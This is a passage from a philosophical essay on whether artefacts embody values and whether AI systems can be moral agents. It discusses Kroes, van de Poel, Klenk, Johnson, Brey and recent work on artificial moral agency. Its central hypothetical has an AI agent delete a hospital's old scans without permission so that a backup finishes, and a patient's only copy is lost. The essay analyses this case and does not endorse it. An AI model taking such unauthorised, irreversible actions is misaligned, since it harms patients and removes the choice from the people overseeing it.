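Joseph Pitt, who defends neutrality in the 2014 volume, thinks designers' intentions are too many to be useful. Engineers, managers, production staff and marketers all make decisions about a product, and every decision involves values. Even if artefacts did embody values, he argues, they would embody so many that nobody could pick out the important ones. He asks of the Long Island roads, "who can tell which ones are Moses'?" This objection has little force against the dike, since the safety norms bind everybody who works on it, but it has more where designers left no such record.

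Michael Klenk developed the worry about evidence in 2020 and added one about change. As Tollon reports the first worry, nobody can observe a designer's intentions, and an engineer who tries to infer them from the finished object will find that several different intentions fit it. Documents help, but two engineers could make physically identical objects and record different purposes for them. This is no problem for Kroes, who already holds that physically identical things can differ in function. A purpose can also exist even if it is hard to discover. But that difficulty is a practical problem for a regulator who has to judge a product whose makers don't say what they intended. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest inferring the embodied value from what happens in various settings, or when people use the product properly. They admit that proper use can bring about different values in different places.

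Klenk's second objection is harder to meet. If the designers' intentions fix an artefact's value, that value can never change, because nobody can alter past intentions. The artefact can only lose the value, by ceasing to contribute to it. A railway embankment built to carry trains may have kept a river out of a village for a century, but on van de Poel and Kroes's condition it has never embodied safety.

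Tollon overstates the problem in saying that use has no bearing at all on value in van de Poel and Kroes's account, since use helps to determine the realized value. They could also say that the embankment comes to embody safety once an engineer strengthens it against floods. But if no engineer ever does, and the villagers simply rely on it, they still have the same reasons to look after it as people elsewhere have to look after a dike. Van de Poel and Kroes themselves treat such reasons as a sign of value. It is odd if the embankment and the dike differ in value only because of what the dike's engineers intended a hundred years ago.

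Tollon adds that if the intentions matter so much, the values seem to be in the designers' minds and not in the technology. The pacemaker example answers this objection, because two teams can have the same admirable intention and only one of them produce a device that saves lives. Van de Poel and Kroes would say that only that device embodies the value.

Klenk's own proposal does not depend on designers' intentions. It uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that something offers to a particular creature. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult and shelter to a small animal. Klenk holds that an artefact embodies a value if it affords valuable actions. Affordances depend on who is there to respond to them, but he argues that they are still objective, just as a tomato is red even when nobody is looking at it. On this view, one can study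 an artefact's value by observing what it enables people to do, and the value can change with the setting. The embankment would also embody a value, even without an engineer's involvement.

A natural bank of earth that kept the river out equally well seems to have value too. The Matterhorn affords climbing, and a sharp stone affords cutting. Peterson had used the mountain as an objection to Verbeek, but the objection is much weaker here, because it is not absurd for a mountain to have value, and Tollon notes that the affordance account leaves open whether technology can have moral agency. However, the account no longer explains what is special about artefacts, which was the point of Kroes's theory.

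Tollon accepts the affordance account but thinks it treats all affordances as if people experienced them alike. Tollon therefore separates merely relevant affordances from meaningful ones, which connect with a person's history and concerns. For example, one walker may see a path as a way out of the forest, while another sees it as the way home. Tollon also grades affordances by how strongly they influence people. Tollon reports that participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37% when British employers began enrolling workers in pensions by default, though everyone could still opt out.

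Force is a useful addition, since a theory of how artefacts influence people should distinguish weak influence from strong. But Tollon's main example is that an AK-47 invites killing more strongly than a small handgun, partly because its designers wanted it to be as lethal as possible, while the handgun may be meant only for self-defence. This brings back the designers' intentions, although Tollon also mentions the rifle's range, which anyone can measure without knowing what its designers wanted.

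## The dispute applied to computers and AI systems (2004 to 2026)

Some computer systems, unlike rifles, perceive their surroundings, select actions and carry them out without step-by-step human direction. These systems are called artificial agents. In the introduction to their 2014 volume, Kroes and Verbeek ask to what extent engineers could use information technology to construct artificial moral agents, a question philosophers had already been arguing about for a decade.

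### Early positions on computers

In an influential 2004 account, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a program could be a moral agent without having a mind, provided that it interacts with its environment, operates autonomously and adapts to what it encounters. Brey points out in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) that this account no longer requires a moral agent to be responsible for its actions. A spam filter that learned to block a charity's appeals might then count as a moral agent, though nobody could sensibly blame it. Verbeek's account has the same drawback, because it also separates agency from blame.

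Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers went further at a workshop in Virginia the same year. According to Brey, they counted even a speed bump as a moral agent, because its designers directed it at cars and it enforces a moral rule. They did not count a pothole as an agent, even if it slowed cars equally well. They left all the responsibility with the people who had put their intentions into the bump.

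Two years later, in *Computer systems*, Johnson argued that computers are moral entities but not, by themselves, moral agents. She tests them against a standard account of action, in which an agent's mental states, including an intending to act, cause a bodily movement whose effects help or harm someone. Johnson grants that computers meet most of these conditions. When a program switches off a life-support machine, for example, the cause is inside the computer and the victim is outside it. But she denies that computers have mental states, and in particular intendings. If two men have the same beliefs about a woman, the same desire to stop her and a gun within reach, but only one of them shoots, Johnson attributes the difference to his freedom.

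Some programs, such as neural networks, are arguably also non-deterministic. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That seems right, but it supports only suspending judgment, not her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents.

Johnson's positive account is more convincing. Designers build a system to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users then start it, so the designer, the system and the user all contribute to what happens. If a landmine kills a child years after a war, neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended that death, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She applies this to a program that breaks into computers and learns to do it better, until its makers no longer know exactly how it works. She says the only difference their ignorance makes is that they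 have taken a risk.

In "Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency", their chapter in the 2014 volume, Johnson and Noorman distinguish three things people may mean by calling an artefact an agent: that it makes a difference to what happens, that it acts for someone, as a literary agent acts for a writer, or that it is autonomous. They accept that artefacts make a moral difference, which they think is close to what Verbeek means when he says that things "contribute" to moral decisions. They also accept talk of artefacts acting for people, as a metaphor. But they warn that "autonomous" is ambiguous, because it can mean working without anyone's help, as a refrigerator does when it keeps its temperature, or being free to act for reasons.

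The comparison with a literary agent is now the most dated part of Johnson and Noorman's argument. A writer gives her agent responsibility as well as a task, because the agent can use her own judgment and come back to renegotiate. According to Johnson and Noorman, people give artefacts only tasks, with well-defined rules, and allow variation only where they don't care about it, such as a few milliseconds in the movement of a clock hand. In late 2026, people use AI agents for software tasks without spelling out the steps, which is much of the agents' appeal, and the agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If people still should not delegate responsibility to these agents, it can't be because the agents have no latitude. Johnson and Noorman also argue that people should keep responsibility because holding them to account influences how they design and use machines.

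Brey uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional moral factor, while a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one. He doesn't call artefacts agents, partly because we can argue with people but can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. But people can now give a language model reasons in plain English, and its behaviour often changes as a result. Brey partly anticipated this when he allowed that some future systems might deliberate about morality. He proposed calling them "quasi-moral agents" because they would still lack free will and the capacity to feel pleasure or pain.

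### Van de Poel on values in AI

In 2020, Ibo van de Poel took the account of embodied value that he had written with Kroes and extended it to AI systems. He wanted to avoid treating AI as a moral agent like a human being, partly for the moral reason that designers who are supposed to respect human autonomy need concepts that distinguish it from machine autonomy.

Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, describes older technical systems as having three building blocks: artefacts, people, and the social rules that people follow. AI systems add artificial agents and technical rules that regulate them. In a hospital, for instance, the scanner is an artefact, the radiologist is one of the people, and privacy law is a social rule. A program that sorts scans by urgency would be an artificial agent, and a coded limit that stops it from closing a case would be a technical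 rule. Van de Poel thinks engineers pay too much attention to the agents and too little to the rules. A system can embody a value even if only some of its parts do, provided that it serves the value because of the parts that people designed for that value.

Like dikes, artificial agents can embody values because people design them. Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that human beings embody values, since they *have* values. Human beings can also embed values in other things, which he says artificial agents cannot do because they have no intentions. This is awkward if an AI agent writes a booking program and includes a privacy safeguard that nobody asked for, because on his account the safeguard embodies privacy only if it results from some person's design efforts.

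An artificial agent can also represent a value without embodying it. If it picks up its values from its surroundings rather than from its designers, it may pick up bad ones. Because it adapts, it can also "disembody" a value that its designers built in, meaning that it changes until it no longer serves that value. But adapting might also help it serve the value in circumstances they never foresaw.

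There is some evidence that designers can build values into AI systems. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert describe tests in text-based games where artificial agents behaved more ethically if they had an added model of morality or ethical instructions in their prompts. They use these results against Joseph Pitt, who ties values to decisions and points out that a bridge doesn't make any. They reply that an artificial agent does choose between options, and that representations of honesty or fairness can affect how it ranks them. The tests don't show that the program cares about honesty, but an account of embodied value doesn't require the program to care.

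Some researchers want to go further and build artificial moral agents that would keep their own behaviour within bounds. One of van de Poel's two reasons against this is that artificial moral intelligence is still far off, partly because we don't fully understand our own. That claim was easier to defend in 2023. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, cites researchers who gave GPT-4 a test of moral development and reported a score in the range of graduate students. Dai doubts that we can learn much from such tests about how a model behaves elsewhere, but machines can clearly produce something that looks like moral reasoning.

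Van de Poel's other reason is that adding a moral reasoner makes a system more complex, and complex systems tend to have more unintended consequences. This reason applies however capable the machines are. He would instead have people monitor how AI systems change and keep the changes reversible, for example by storing earlier versions. Monitoring also adds complexity, but an operator who can restore an earlier version doesn't need to have predicted what would go wrong.

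A more basic objection, from 2023, is that values and AI are produced together, so nobody can embed one in the other. On this view, values are things people care about, their meaning changes, and people attribute them to a system because of what it does in society. For example, the designers of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts missiles, meant it to protect Israeli lives, while its opponents may associate it with domination. If Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, the code stays the same, and it is unclear whether the system still embodies the value of protecting lives.

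Van de Poel could reply that the system still embodies that value but now realizes it less often. If the new tactic became normal, he would have to say that the system no longer embodies the value, just as a dike stops embodying safety once the sea has risen above it. I don't think that is absurd. The objection shows that designers can't check a system's values by reading its code, but van de Poel already accepts this, since he insists on studying the whole system.

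### An agent deletes some files

Suppose an administrator at a small hospital asks an AI agent to make sure that the nightly backup, which keeps failing, finishes by morning. The agent finds that the disk is full, so it deletes a folder of scans that nobody has opened for years, and the backup finishes. Nobody had told it whether it could delete files. A week later a doctor needs one of those scans to see whether a patient's tumour has grown, and there is no other copy.

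Floridi and Sanders could call the program a moral agent and still not hold it responsible. For Johnson, the developers, the program and the administrator produced the loss together, and the developers, the administrator and whoever gave the program permission to delete files all took a risk. Brey's terms fit less well. They class the program as an accidental moral factor, like the pothole, because neither its designers nor its users intended the loss. But unlike a pothole, which doesn't form in order to slow traffic, the program deleted the scans so that the backup could finish.

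Kroes's account implies that the agent has a function only because people designed it for one, and that the intentions involved are theirs. Under the condition he and van de Poel set for embodied value, the agent embodies data safety if its developers trained it to protect data and it normally does so because of that training. In that case, it failed to realize the value on this occasion. If the developers never considered data safety, the agent doesn't embody it and the loss is a side effect. Only people are responsible in either case, and van de Poel adds, in discussing recommender systems that create filter bubbles, that designers acquire a duty to redesign a system once it causes harm systematically.

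The account is harder to apply here because the agent learned its behaviour. Kroes described an engineer who starts with a black box and has to find or construct the right contents. With a trained model, engineers choose the architecture, the data and what to reward, and the training process produces the contents. One could say, as Johnson says of her program, that the model learns as people programmed it to learn. This answer works for behaviour that the training was meant to produce. For example, an agent that is honest because its makers trained it to be honest meets the condition as well as a dike does.

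It works less well for the deletion. Perhaps the developers rewarded finished tasks, and this also made the agent ready to clear obstacles. Nobody designed the agent for this readiness, so it would have to be a by-product, like a car's exhaust. But exhaust isn't a means to anything, and deleting the scans was a means to finishing the backup. Kroes's account covers the aims of designers and users, but not aims that an artefact has acquired. He could deny that the agent has aims, but he would need a theory of what having an aim requires, which the dual nature thesis doesn't include.

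Verbeek's theory is better at explaining what happened to the administrator. She saw a message that the backup had finished, and never had to consider whether to give up the old scans. Ultrasound turned what had been fate into a choice, whereas here the technology hid a choice that a technician would once have had to make. On Verbeek's view, the administrator and the agent share the aim of clearing the disk, though she and the other people involved would take responsibility. His advice to designers also applies, since they could have guessed that people would stop looking at the disk.

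Now suppose there was no administrator. At three in the morning one program notices the failed backup and passes the job to the agent, and another program files the report. The agent isn't shaping anybody's perception or choice. Verbeek holds that moral agency requires both humans and things, so he seems committed to saying that the deletion involved none. That may be true, but then hybrid agency can't help the hospital work out who should answer for the deletion. He could trace it back to whoever connected the programs, as Johnson does with the landmine, but that explains the event by earlier human intentions, which is the kind of explanation he found inadequate for ultrasound. He could also point out that the doctor now has to decide without the scan. That is a good example of mediation, but it concerns her decision about the patient and not the deletion.

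### Recent arguments about artificial moral agency

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the literature into two camps. Accommodating views hold that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires. Sceptical views hold that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Someone could hold both views, since the sceptical claim is only about current systems.

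Semler's Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), combines them. Semler argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, so AI systems could be moral agents, but that existing ones lack mental states and moral understanding. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. Existing systems are neither, which would make the deletion a mere behaviour, like a sneeze. Semler concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to such systems even if their outputs are reliable, because something that should have been a moral action then becomes a mere behaviour. I find this hard to accept as a general rule. If a machine allocated ambulances with fewer fatal mistakes than people make, the patients who survived would have little reason to object that nobody had acted.

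The thesis opens with an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people. Semler asks whether our view of TJ's moral agency should change if we learned that someone had designed TJ in a lab. The answer should presumably be no, because Semler's approach is functionalist and considers what a being can do, not what it is made of. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as the capacity for intentional agency, choosing between alternatives and controlling the resulting actions. This definition does not exclude a being that somebody made. On this account, moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will. Most animals lack moral cognition, but AI systems with free will might eventually become candidates for moral responsibility.

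In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends the sceptical side. He argues that a being can be morally responsible only if it can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own. To do this, the being must have intentionality of its own, and he thinks that language models, like thermometers, have only derived intentionality. He concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. If the argument worked, it would give Kroes the missing reason for denying that the hospital's agent has aims.

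A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks one partly at random, and Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But an agent that always took the most likely option might have deleted the scans too, so the randomness was never the best evidence for agency. His description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict the next piece of human text, without sampling, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and receives rewards for the results. This is the stage most likely to have taught the agent to clear obstacles. Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality might have a physical basis, so describing the mechanism is not enough to rule it out. He has to rely on John Searle's older argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding, and philosophers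 still dispute that argument.

Dai tests AI against three conditions for responsibility that Christian List and Philip Pettit set out for groups and other agents. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Dai mainly doubts that a language model has this control, and concludes that AI is not a moral agent even on a thin conception of agency. The argument was more persuasive in April 2024, when most models only produced text for someone to read. The hospital's agent, by contrast, could delete the folder or leave it alone. It is now harder to say whether the agent could judge what the scans were worth to a patient.

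*Asymmetric Communication* treats moral agency as a standing that people confer within their practices, and regards a system's capacities as secondary. This would explain why the arguments about capacities never seem to end. It also matters who confers that standing, because the hospital and the developer would both benefit if people blamed the program, while the patient would get neither compensation nor a meaningful apology. Johnson and Noorman similarly worried that assigning moral agency to a whole system of people and machines might leave responsibility "everywhere and nowhere".

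*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a review of 33 papers on the ethics of AI agents, includes a distinction more useful to the hospital. A system can be technically autonomous, meaning it works without help, and still only advise on decisions. If the agent had found the full disk, listed the old scans and waited for permission, the administrator could have made the choice herself. But if she received hundreds of such requests a night, she would probably approve them without reading them.
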